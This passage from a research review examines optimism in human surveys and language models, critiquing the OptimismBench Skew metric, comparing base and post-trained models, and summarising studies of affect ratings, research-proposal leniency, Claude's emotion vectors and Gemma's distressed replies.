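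This result counts against the idea that a group-centred culture is enough to remove unrealistic optimism, but it is weak evidence that Indians in general are more optimistic than the English. The English participants all worked for one employer, and fewer than half of the staff invited took part, whereas researchers in India went door to door and nobody refused. Differences within India were also larger than the difference between the countries. Better-off Indians rated their chances of good events 3.7 points above their peers', while less well-off Indians rated theirs 2.6 points below. The English showed no clear bias for good events.

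### What could distort a country's score

Translation can raise or lower a whole country's average. Psychologists translated the materials for the student survey into 39 languages, and the team checked the translations by translating them back into English. Baranski and colleagues then compared how the six statements correlated with one another in each country. The patterns were very similar across countries, with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.96 for different places within one country. But as with the word ratings, the correlations can be high even if a translation raises or lowers every score in a country. Wording that raised one country's average by 0.2 could move it many places in the ranking, because 0.2 is the standard deviation of the 61 country averages. Baranski and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out such shifts, and say that large cross-cultural studies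 rarely can.

Small samples add uncertainty. Based on the published figures, scores within one country have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. With 158 people in Russia and 281 in South Korea, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 0.14. This is larger than the observed difference of 0.10, so the survey cannot establish which country is more optimistic. Surveying students rather than other adults seems to matter less. In an earlier draft of the paper, Baranski and colleagues compared the two groups in four countries and found no significant difference in Ukraine, Serbia or Turkey. In China, students scored 3.37 and other adults 3.47.

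Response styles, or habits of using a rating scale in a certain way, are harder to rule out. A tendency to agree could explain why Brazil comes first on a single question but 48th on a test with reversed statements. The Philippines also drops, from 7th of 22 to 51st of 61. However, Brazilians do not choose high numbers for everything. Brazil came 9th on the Global Flourishing Study's combined index of happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships, which is also scored from 0 to 10. Differences between students and the general population could also explain part of Brazil's drop.

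Helliwell, De Neve and Aknin, who edit the World Happiness Report, argue that asking people to rate their lives with a single question is the best way to measure well-being and gives results that are comparable across the world. Their argument applies less easily to optimism, because a survey that uses a single hopeful statement doesn't correct for people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. In *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their survey measures most aspects of well-being with one question each.

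*A critique of eight country studies using the Global Flourishing Study* (Blanchflower, 2026) argues that the study's team published the same results repeatedly and ignored the effect of interview method. The repetition has little bearing on the country averages, but the interview method could change the ranking. *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates Using Interviewers Versus Online Data* (Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui, 2025) found that people generally reported higher well-being to a telephone interviewer than online. The survey used only online questionnaires in seven of the richest countries and both methods in the other fifteen. If people also report more optimism to an interviewer, the survey makes poorer countries look too optimistic compared with richer ones. The study's team at Harvard calls some of the criticisms "quite reasonable", including the one about interview method.

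The size of the distortion is unknown. In a related analysis of age and well-being, Blanchflower and Bryson (2026) point out that people were not randomly assigned to telephone or online interviews, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. Interview method is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because optimism was still lower in richer countries in the student survey, where everyone answered on the same website.

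### Comparing countries with languages

Seven of the ten languages ranked by word happiness each correspond fairly well to a single country. The table lists these seven from most to least positive vocabulary, with their countries' optimism scores.

| Language | Country | Student survey (1 to 5) | Global Flourishing Study (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Brazil | 3.23 | 9.22 |
| Indonesian | Indonesia | 3.59 | 9.15 |
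| French | France | 3.15 | – |
| German | Germany | 3.37 | 7.50 |
| Russian | Russia | 3.51 | – |
| Korean | South Korea | 3.41 | – |
| Chinese | China | 3.41 | – |

The countries' optimism scores in the student survey do not follow the ranking of their languages by word happiness. With only seven countries, the rank correlation of about −0.27 is no evidence of a relationship. France has the lowest optimism score of the seven, although French ranks third for word happiness. Russia has the second-highest score, although Russian ranks fifth.

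In the Global Flourishing Study, Brazil, Indonesia and Germany rank in the same order for optimism as their languages do, but three countries would match by chance one time in six. Including Hong Kong would extend the match to a fourth language, but most people there speak Cantonese, and the city is a poor substitute for mainland China, which joined the survey too late to be in these figures.

If Brazil ranked first among the seven countries in the student survey, as it does in the Global Flourishing Study, the correlation would change from −0.27 to about +0.41. Because one country's rank can reverse the sign, this comparison is too weak to support a claim in either direction.

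Even a close match would be hard to interpret. Mexicans may have chosen extreme points on the scale when they rated words. If they also do this in optimism surveys, Spanish words and Mexican people would both score high for a reason unrelated to optimism.

Spanish, English and Arabic are missing from the table because no single country can represent them. In the student survey, Spanish-speaking countries range from 3.33 in Spain to 3.83 in Mexico, which is more than half the range of the whole survey. A baseline for Spanish would need to weight each country by its share of the text:

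baseline = Σ (country's share of the text × country's optimism score)

If the text comes only from Spain and Mexico, in equal shares, the baseline is 0.5 × 3.33 + 0.5 × 3.83 = 3.58. If 80 percent comes from Spain, the baseline falls to 3.43. Developers rarely know these shares, because they can't always tell where the author of a web page in Spanish lives.

English is harder to match to a single optimism score. The United States scores 3.22, the United Kingdom 3.31 and Australia 3.12, but English is also an official language in Nigeria (3.77), Kenya (3.75) and Singapore (3.08). These scores cover almost the whole range of the survey, and many people who write English online live in countries where it isn't an official language.

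The surveys give conflicting results for Arabic-speaking countries. Egypt, where most of the raters of Arabic words lived, was among Gallup's five lowest countries but came 14th of 22 in the Global Flourishing Study. The student survey did not include Egypt, but its two Arabic-speaking samples, Jordan (3.48) and Palestine (3.54), were above the world average. The Arabic word list is also based on subtitles, which may be translations of dialogue written in other countries.

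The same problem is milder for French, since Senegal, where French was long the official language, scores 3.49 and France scores 3.15. It is milder still for Portuguese, because Portugal (3.15) scores close to Brazil.

### Which human baseline suits which measurement

The best baseline for the tone of a model's answers is human text of the same kind in the same language, scored by the same method. Optimism surveys are unsuitable because people who say they are pessimistic can still write cheerful recipes and polite emails. If a model's answers are warmer in Portuguese than in Russian, researchers should look for an explanation in Portuguese and Russian text.

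The surveys are a suitable baseline when a model answers the same questionnaire. The six-statement test is better than a single question, because a model that agrees with most statements could look optimistic on a single question. The expected differences are small, at most 0.44 points among the seven countries in the table (between Indonesia and France), so researchers would need many answers in each language to detect them. They should also use the same translations that people answered. Stated values need a different baseline, such as the World Values Survey.

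Studies of unrealistic optimism provide the closest human evidence to compare with a model's probability estimates. A model cannot divorce or develop heart disease, so researchers cannot simply copy the comparison these studies make between oneself and others. They can instead ask the model for the chance that the user will divorce and, separately, the chance that a similar person will. Where statistics exist, they can also compare the model's estimates with how often the event happens, which most studies of people's optimism do not do.

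Questions about a country's future need another baseline, because people are often more hopeful about themselves than about their country. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, people rated the pandemic's impact on themselves as less serious than its impact on their country, according to *Public perceptions of health and economic impacts during COVID-19*, which covers surveys from 2020 to 2022. *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future* describes similar findings from several Western countries and Turkey, but its Chinese participants were as hopeful about their country as about themselves. A model that learned this difference might give more hopeful answers about the national economy in Chinese than in English, but equally hopeful answers about a user's career in both languages.

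## Optimism in models' probability estimates

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested for optimistic bias in models' probability estimates. They studied 16 post-trained models and eleven pairs of base and post-trained models, and compared six languages. They concluded that most models are optimistic, that post-training sets the direction of the bias, and that models do not inherit the differences in positivity between human languages.

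The study gives good evidence that post-training changes the probabilities a model states, sometimes by a lot. Its evidence against optimism being inherited from pretraining text is weak, because the language comparison includes no base models and a model can get a high "optimism" score by giving high numbers to every question, including questions about failure.

### Two questions about one outcome

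Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios with uncertain outcomes, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing shop that might start selling online. They asked each model for the chance of success, from 0 to 100, and separately for the chance of failure. The wording changed as little as possible, so "passes the exam" became "does not pass the exam". One of the two must happen, so the chances should add up to 100. The score for a scenario is:

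Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72 percent chance of passing. When asked for the chance of not passing, it gave 20 percent, which implies an 80 percent chance of passing. The Skew is 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a negative Skew pessimistic and a positive one optimistic, so this pair counts as pessimistic, although GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0 over all the scenarios. Skew uses only stated probabilities and does not cover how models say they feel about gains and losses.

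None of the 60 scenarios states any odds. As a control, the models answered 15 questions that did, for example about a graduate programme that admits 25 percent of its applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the Skew was zero. The models' answers to opposite questions failed to add up only when they had to estimate the odds themselves.

Cho and Koshiyama asked each question five or ten times and excluded answers of exactly 50, which they treat as refusals. These made up 2 to 30 percent of answers, depending on the model. Including them changes each model's Skew by at most 1.3 points.

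### Fourteen positive scores and two negative ones

Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive Skew, ranging from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. The two exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. The margins of error were about two to three points, so chance is unlikely to explain whether any of the 16 scores was positive or negative.

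Smaller models scored higher than larger ones from the same company at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not at Mistral. Even at Anthropic, size cannot fully explain the scores, because Sonnet scored lower than the larger Opus.

The scores were stable in the models Cho and Koshiyama checked. Shortening or lengthening the instructions did not change the sign of any score. Describing the person in the scenario as "you" or "a close friend" moved the scores of two models by less than 2 points, so flattery of the user is an unlikely cause. Adding one sentence of good or bad news to a scenario changed the estimates much more. Estimates for the good-news and bad-news versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet, but GPT-5.4 kept its positive Skew and Sonnet its negative one.

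Models therefore differ in some stable tendency, but there is good reason to doubt that the tendency is optimism.

### A consistent optimist scores zero

The formula can be rearranged:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the two answers does not change the Skew. A model that gave the student a 20 percent chance of passing and a 72 percent chance of not passing would also score −8. A model that gave success 100 percent and failure 0 percent in every scenario would have a Skew of zero, and so would a model that gave success 0 percent and failure 100 percent. Cho and Koshiyama open their paper with a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70 percent and its chance of failure at 15 percent. The Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic, even though the model gives success a much higher probability than failure.

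Skew measures whether the two estimates add up to too much or too little. If both kinds of question count equally, it is also twice the difference between a model's average answer and 50. A Skew of +10 means an average answer of 55, and a Skew of −8 means an average answer of 46.

A more natural measure of optimism is a model's estimated chance of success minus its estimated chance of failure. The absolute difference means little because nobody knows the true odds in these scenarios. But all the models judged the same scenarios, so a larger difference indicates a more optimistic model. Cho and Koshiyama published the average estimates of success and failure for six models, from a smaller run with five answers per question. The last column below is calculated from those averages.

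| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | P(success) − P(failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

The two measures identify different models as optimistic. Gemini Pro and Haiku are optimistic by Skew, but their probability estimates favour failure over success by more than Sonnet's do. Their positive Skew scores come entirely from high estimates of failure, which is the opposite of what people usually mean by optimism.

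Cho and Koshiyama recognise part of the problem when they attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to "joint inflation rather than directional optimism". But they also compare each average with 50 and conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities while judging risks almost accurately. The true average need not be 50. If success were 43 percent likely on average, Sonnet's estimates of success would be accurate and its estimates of failure too low.

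The same confusion affects their test of a warning. They told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they say removes about a third of its Skew of +10. If the average covers both kinds of question equally, this fall lowers Skew by 7.2 points, which is most of it. But the figures are hard to reconcile, because a Skew of +10 implies a starting average of 55, not the 49.5 they report. If a model followed the warning perfectly, lowering its estimates of success and raising those of failure by the same amount, its Skew would not change.

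### Neutral questions also fail to add up

If Skew reflected optimism, it should disappear when neither outcome is good or bad. Li, He and Li (2026) ran such a test in *Beyond Calibration*, though for a different purpose. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of which applies. In most items, the label describes whether one sentence follows from another. They asked models "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", and checked whether the two probabilities added up to 1.

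They obtained probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the pairs added up to 105.4 percent on average. When the researchers instead calculated them from the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next token, the pairs added up to only 73.6 percent. By the OptimismBench formula, the same model would be mildly optimistic (+5.4) by the first method and extremely pessimistic (−26.4) by the second, on questions that have nothing to do with success.

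The more relevant figure is +5.4, because the models in OptimismBench wrote out their estimates. It is about as high as the Skew of Haiku, Gemini Flash 3 and GLM-4.5-Air. Scores above +10 are harder to dismiss, but Li and colleagues tested only two models, and the only general language model of the two was not among the 16 in OptimismBench. Researchers would need to put neutral questions to the OptimismBench models to find out how much of their Skew depends on whether outcomes are good or bad.

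The word "not" might cause some of this. In the written answers from Qwen3.8-27B, nearly all the excess came from statements with "not", which averaged 4.6 points too high, compared with 0.9 for statements without it. OptimismBench uses "not" only in its questions about failure, and Haiku, GPT-5.4 and Gemini Pro all gave higher estimates for failure than for success. Also asking about "fails the exam" and "does not fail the exam" would separate the effect of negation from the effect of the outcome.

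### Base models and their post-trained versions

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with their post-trained versions. The table gives each model's Skew and the share of each base model's answers that the researchers could use. Small mismatches in the changes are due to rounding.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change | Usable base answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | at least 91% |
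| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | 58–63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | 58–63% |
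| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | at least 91% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | 10.6% |

Skew fell in all five pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models and rose in all four pairs of Meta's Llama models. Gemma and Mistral have one pair each, too few to show a pattern.

Cho and Koshiyama sometimes describe the Qwen result as post-training that "compresses" bias. This fits three of the pairs, but not Qwen3-4B, which started close to zero and ended at −15.5, or Qwen3-1.7B, which was already negative and became more so. It is also too strong to say that post-training sets the sign of the Skew. Qwen2.5-7B had a positive Skew before and after, and the two largest Qwen models in the main test scored +11.2 and +9.6, though there were no base versions for comparison.

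Missing answers could explain the shift in the Mistral pair, but probably not in the two larger Llama pairs. The researchers asked for replies in JSON, a structured data format, which base models often failed to produce. For the two larger Llama models, about 40 percent of the answers were unusable. To cancel the shift in Llama-3.1-70B, these answers would have had to average about +35, while the usable ones averaged −3.1. For Llama-3.1-8B, they would have had to average about +52. Such large differences are unlikely, especially since the failures were about equally common for both kinds of question. In the Mistral pair, however, nearly nine tenths of the base model's answers are missing, and an average of +4.9 among them would be enough to remove the whole shift.

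Chance is also unlikely to explain shifts of 15 points or more, but it is less clear how far the pattern generalises. If post-training were equally likely to move a model up or down, all five Qwen pairs would move the same way one time in 16, and all four Llama pairs one time in eight. Cho and Koshiyama give probabilities half as large, which would be right if they had predicted the directions in advance. Models in one family also go through similar post-training, so the nine pairs are closer to two independent observations than to nine.

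The shifts may have little to do with whether outcomes are good or bad. Skew is twice the distance of the average answer from 50, so the base version of Llama-3.2-1B gave an average answer of about 33, and the post-trained version about 54. For Gemma, the average rose from about 41 to 68. A base model that ignored the scenario and wrote 33 every time would have a Skew of −34, almost the same as that of the base Llama-3.2-1B. Separate averages for success and failure would show whether the base models ignored the scenarios, but the paper gives them only for the six post-trained models above. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias* (2026) proposes that post-training has a similar side effect on models that grade texts, biasing their scores.

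Cho and Koshiyama suggest that differences in post-training may explain the split between families, but they did not test this. Qwen's post-training combined DPO with reinforcement learning that they say rewarded truthfulness. Llama's used DPO with more weight on helpfulness, which earlier research has linked to overconfidence.

The base models' scores also differ greatly within a family, from −33.7 to +1.9 for Llama and from −12.4 to +16.1 for Qwen3. Models in a family probably share most of their pretraining text, so the text alone cannot explain their scores. A small base model may be worse at following a long set of instructions about probabilities.

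### Six languages

To compare languages, Cho and Koshiyama gave 17 post-trained models the scenarios and instructions in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. Fourteen of the models were also in the main test. The standard deviation of scores was 7.2 points across models in the same language, but only 1.5 points across languages for the same model. The ratio of these standard deviations is 4.7, calculated before rounding. The abstract mistakenly calls it a ratio of variances, which would be about 22.

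Which model someone uses therefore affects Skew much more than which language they write in. This counts against the simplest form of inheritance. However, the study's design probably exaggerates the contrast, because Cho and Koshiyama replaced scenarios on which the models gave very similar answers, leaving those on which models tend to disagree.

They also conclude that models "do not inherit the language-positivity gradient" that Dodds and colleagues found in human text. The ratio cannot establish this, because the gaps between languages could be much smaller than the differences between models and still follow the same order as in human text. No one knows how large the gaps should be if models did inherit the gradient, because there is no rule for converting a lead of 0.7 points in word happiness into points of Skew.

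The reported averages are also inconsistent. The averages for the six languages range from +5.0 to +6.4 in the paper's text, but from +6.5 to +8.1 in its table. Averaging the 17 scores for each language gives the table's figures. The spread between languages is similar in both versions, at 1.4 and 1.6 points.

### Do the scores follow the human order?

The most direct check is to compare the six languages' ranking by Skew with their ranking by word happiness. The table below shows both rankings, along with scores for three models that show how much the pattern varies.

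| Language | Rank by word happiness | Average Skew | Rank by Skew | GLM-4.7-flash | Gemini Flash 3 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1 | +8.0 | 2 | +18.0 | +6.0 | +15.2 |
| English | 2 | +6.7 | 5 | +16.6 | +5.1 | +9.6 |
| Arabic | 3 | +7.5 | 3 | +17.9 | +6.3 | +15.0 |
| Russian | 4 | +8.1 | 1 | +17.1 | +7.1 | +17.0 |
| Korean | 5 | +6.5 | 6 | +14.1 | +6.9 | +15.6 |
| Chinese | 6 | +7.4 | 4 | +12.1 | +7.5 | +20.1 |

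The rank correlation is 0.31, but with only six languages, a random order would correlate with the human order at least this strongly 28 percent of the time. The correlation would have to reach about 0.83 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Tiny differences can also change the correlation. Russian leads Spanish by 0.04 points, and swapping them would raise the correlation to 0.49. Arabic leads Chinese by 0.05 points, and swapping them instead would lower it to 0.14. The human order is also uncertain, because Arabic and Russian are close in word happiness. Putting Russian ahead would give a correlation of 0.43.

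The correlation with the human order varies widely between models, and is positive in eight and negative in nine. GLM-4.7-flash follows the human order closely, with a correlation of 0.83, while Gemini Flash 3 nearly reverses it, at −0.89. Language makes little difference on average but a large difference in some models. Mistral Small, for example, scores more than 10 points higher in Chinese, where its score is highest, than in English, where it is lowest.

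Comparing only Spanish and Chinese, the two ends of the human order, gives no clearer answer. Spanish has a higher Skew in nine of the 17 models and a lower one in eight. Its average lead is 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 if the models are treated as independent. Spanish has a higher Skew than English in 13 models, as expected if models inherit the human order. But Russian also has a higher Skew than English in 11 models, although it ranks below English in word happiness.

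These results don't support inheritance, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. They also cannot show that post-training removed a gradient, because there are no base-model scores in the same languages. Translation adds another uncertainty, since the sums could differ because of grammar if negation is more prominent in one language's questions than in another's.

Researchers could run a better test with existing material. Cho and Koshiyama released all their responses, so researchers could calculate the chance of success minus the chance of failure for every model and language, then ask the same base models the translated questions. Even then, rating habits could explain part of the human order.

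### Recommendations instead of estimates

In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly the models would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative, each from 0 to 100. They scored the answers with the same formula as for the probabilities, and the sign reversed in six models. Llama 3.3-70B went from +13.1 for probabilities to −69.6 for recommendations, and GPT-5.4 went from +10.0 to −37.4. Only Mistral Large's score stayed positive, at +5.5. When the models rated the significance of opportunities and risks, all seven scores were positive, from +16.2 to +42.3.

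Cho and Koshiyama interpret the negative scores as caution and the positive ones as attention to opportunities, and conclude that a model has no single tilt across tasks. That conclusion is reasonable, but the scores do not show caution or optimism, because these ratings need not add up to 100. Llama's score means that its two recommendations totalled about 30, so it supported both options weakly. In one scenario, a council could approve a bike lane proposal in its current form or set it aside for further study. A model could sensibly dislike both options and prefer an amended proposal. It could also rate both a venture's opportunities and its risks as highly significant.

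The pilot is better evidence that the kind of question strongly affects how high a model's estimates are. It is small, and it includes neither of the two Claude models with a negative Skew, so it cannot show whether they are also unusual when they give advice.

### How people answer paired questions

Cho and Koshiyama had no human participants and list a matched human comparison as future work. Without that comparison, it is hard to know what a model that had inherited human tendencies would score.

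It might score zero. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, reviews experiments in which people estimated the chances of two opposite events. Individual sums varied, but they averaged 1, as probability theory requires. Costello and Watts explain this with a model of imperfect memory. A person estimates a chance by counting remembered cases and misreads each case with a small probability d. The average estimate for an event with true probability P is then:

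average estimate = P + d − 2dP

With d = 0.1, an event with a true chance of 80 percent gets an average estimate of 74 percent, and its opposite gets 26 percent instead of 20. Both estimates move towards 50 percent but still add up to 100, so random errors of this kind would give people a Skew of zero. Optimism would too, as long as their answers were consistent. People's optimism in surveys is therefore no reason to expect a positive Skew from a model that imitates them.

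In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) used data from Americans who had estimated the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning particular states in 2020. The participants' probabilities for opposite outcomes did not always add up to 100%. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same questions, along with each participant's age, education and other details, and its probabilities added up almost exactly. But GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series, scored +10.0 on OptimismBench, which suggests that the type of question matters here too.

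*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) applied the same formula to the percentages that people and 19 models attach to opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely". The models' pairs summed to closer to 100 than people's did. None of these studies covers several languages. A proper test of inheritance would need people's answers to the OptimismBench questions in each language, since word happiness measures something else.

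### Newer models

OptimismBench does not appear to have been replicated on newer models. The nearest evidence is from *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tested seven of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The questions came with records to reason from. In one example, three news sources disagree about whether a factory will close, and the records show how accurate some of them have been. Potash asked for the chance that a source was careful and, in a separate conversation, the chance that it was careless. These are opposites, like the pairs in OptimismBench.

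The probabilities of such alternatives added up to almost exactly 1, with a typical deviation of at most 0.02 for every model, or 2 points on OptimismBench's scale. The models made larger errors when they had to combine several uncertain judgments. Potash compared each direct estimate with the one implied by the model's own answers to simpler questions. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct estimates tended to be higher than the implied ones, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. Potash takes the lack of a common direction as a sign that the errors come from each model's own training. OptimismBench also found large differences between models.

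In each of the seven models, the least consistent answers also had at least twice the average error of the consistent ones. A high or low Skew could therefore be a useful warning that a model's estimates are unreliable, even if it does not measure optimism.

The newer models' estimates may total closer to 100 because the models are more capable, or because they could calculate from the records. The older models in OptimismBench also scored zero when a question stated the odds. Only repeating the 60 open-ended scenarios with the newer models would show whether their estimates still total more than 100.

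## Emotional tone before and after post-training

Some of the positive tilt in models' answers seems to exist before post-training. One base model rated the pleasure of winning money as stronger than the pain of losing it. Another was as lenient towards weak research ideas as its post-trained version. In these studies, post-training most often makes the tone calmer, with less anger and less excitement, rather than simply more cheerful. None of these studies compares languages, so they measure the level of positivity but not how it differs between languages.

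### How winning and losing would feel

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine post-trained models and one base model how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 in a lottery with even odds. The models answered on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In the main condition, each amount came in a separate prompt, so the models couldn't compare it with the other amounts.

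The researchers then fitted a curve to the ratings:

rating = β × amount^ρ for gains, and −β × amount^ρ for losses

Gains and losses each have their own β and ρ. β is the size of the rating for £1, and ρ describes how fast ratings grow with the amount. If ρ is 1, doubling the money doubles the rating, while if ρ is close to 0, the amount hardly affects the rating. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, β was 18.4 and ρ was 0.20 for gains, so the curve gives 18.4 for winning £1 and 18.4 × 10^0.20 = 29.2 for winning £10. For losses, β was 15.3 and ρ was 0.17, which gives −15.3 for losing £1 and −22.6 for losing £10.

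β was higher for gains in eight of the nine post-trained models, by between 1.2 and 24.3 points. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the largest difference. It rated wins of £6 or more at almost +50, but losses of the same size at only about −25. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses more intensely than gains below about £2 and less intensely above it. People who did the same task in an earlier study rated gains and losses about equally.

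The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, also favoured gains, with a β of 36.9 against 28.3 for losses. The asymmetry appeared in 62 percent of the 60 simulated participants, each a separate series of prompts to the model. Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary. It comes from an earlier round of data collection, in which the prompts lacked some spaces between sentences and did not state that the chance of winning was 50 percent. The provider withdrew the model before the main study, so they could not repeat the test. The main study did not include the post-trained version of this model, and the most closely related model it tested was Llama 3.1 70B, the exception. The result suggests that the asymmetry can arise in pretraining, but it does not show whether post-training makes it stronger or weaker.

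The asymmetry largely vanished when two of the post-trained models rated all the outcomes in one prompt. For OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, β was 1.6 for both gains and losses, and for Kimi it was slightly higher for losses. ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. Marks and Vollberg argue that a model given only one amount has to rely on general associations between money and feelings, whereas a model given a list can compare each rating with the others. The list format might also encourage evenly spaced answers. However, the curves partly straightened even when the models rated one amount at a time and could see their earlier ratings.

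Most of the asymmetry also disappeared in a separate task, where the models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. The asymmetry seems to appear mainly when the models answer isolated questions about feelings, and to have little influence on their decisions.

Marks and Vollberg use the Pollyanna hypothesis to explain how pretraining could produce this habit. Bad events usually affect people more strongly than good ones, but a model that learns the value of outcomes from how people talk could "inherit language's positive skew rather than experience's negative one". This is plausible, but the hypothesis is about how often people use pleasant words, while the ratings are about how strong a feeling is. People could write about wins more often than losses and still describe the losses as more intense. Marks and Vollberg accept that the evidence is not decisive and propose comparing the ratings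 with the emotional content of a model's training text.

### Leniency towards weak research ideas

*SoundnessBench* (2026) directly compares a base model with its post-trained version on a different kind of positivity, leniency toward weak research proposals. It tests how well models recognise unsound proposals, using experts' judgments as the standard. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recognised 19.0 percent of the weak proposals and 92.5 percent of the strong ones, and the post-trained version recognised 19.2 and 92.8 percent. The base model was no stricter, which suggests that training to please users did not cause the leniency.

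A more aggressive prompt was enough to reverse this leniency. The base model then recognised 98.7 percent of the weak proposals but only 3.4 percent of the strong ones, and the post-trained model moved in the same direction, to 89.3 and 17.2 percent. Both models were poor at telling good proposals from bad, and their verdicts depended mostly on the prompt. Pretraining may have given them a favourable default answer, but not a firm belief that research ideas are good.

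### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied the calculations inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for an emotion such as "gloomy", the researchers had Claude write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that way. They did the same for 170 other emotion words and averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion. The pattern, or emotion vector, is a difference between averages:

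vector for "gloomy" = average for gloomy stories − average across all emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that vary in emotionally neutral text. The more closely Claude's activations at some point in a new text resemble a concept's vector, the more active that concept is there.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When the researchers changed only the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking, from safe to dangerous, the emotion vectors' activity changed. The vectors also influence behaviour. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity made it prefer that activity more, and adding the "hostile" vector made it prefer the activity less. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that Claude has feelings.

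To study post-training, they applied the same vectors to the base model and the finished one, just before each began its reply. The two models' activity correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones, so much of the pattern was there before post-training. Post-training made "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" more active, and "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" less active. These changes were very similar for neutral and difficult questions (correlation 0.90), so post-training seems to have shifted Claude's general tone, not just its reactions to painful subjects.

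Post-training also made the tone of this model's replies less cheerful. When a user called it basically perfect, the base model wrote that it was flattered, while the post-trained model wrote that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable".

The comparison has two weaknesses. In one reply, the base model described itself as "an AI assistant created by Anthropic", so it had probably learned from more than ordinary human writing. The vectors also come from Claude's own stories, and the choice of stories affects the vectors. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) built emotion vectors for two open models, first from stories by Apertus and then from stories by Gemma. The vectors from Gemma's stories matched human ratings of arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is) more than twice as well as those from Apertus's stories.

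Sofroniew and colleagues also assume that a vector means the same thing before and after post-training. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) supports this assumption. It compared base and post-trained models of three sizes, using the main axis along which their emotion vectors differ from one another. Post-training raised the axis's correlation with human ratings of pleasantness by 0.056, which is well below the threshold of 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance and could be due to chance. Pretraining appears to supply the representations of emotions, and post-training changes which of them are active when the assistant replies.

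### Distress after repeated failure

The direction of the change depends on the developer. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) measured how often models write as if distressed. In a typical task, a user kept rejecting the model's answers to an impossible number puzzle. Another model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5 in over 70 percent of eight-round conversations. Models outside the Gemma and Gemini families did so in less than 1 percent.

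To find out where this came from, Soligo and colleagues took 20 frustrated replies by Gemma, cut them off partway and had Claude paraphrase them. Base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo then continued each fragment 50 times. Every base model averaged 1.5 or less on the puzzles, and between 1.5 (Qwen) and 2.3 (OLMo) on text questions.

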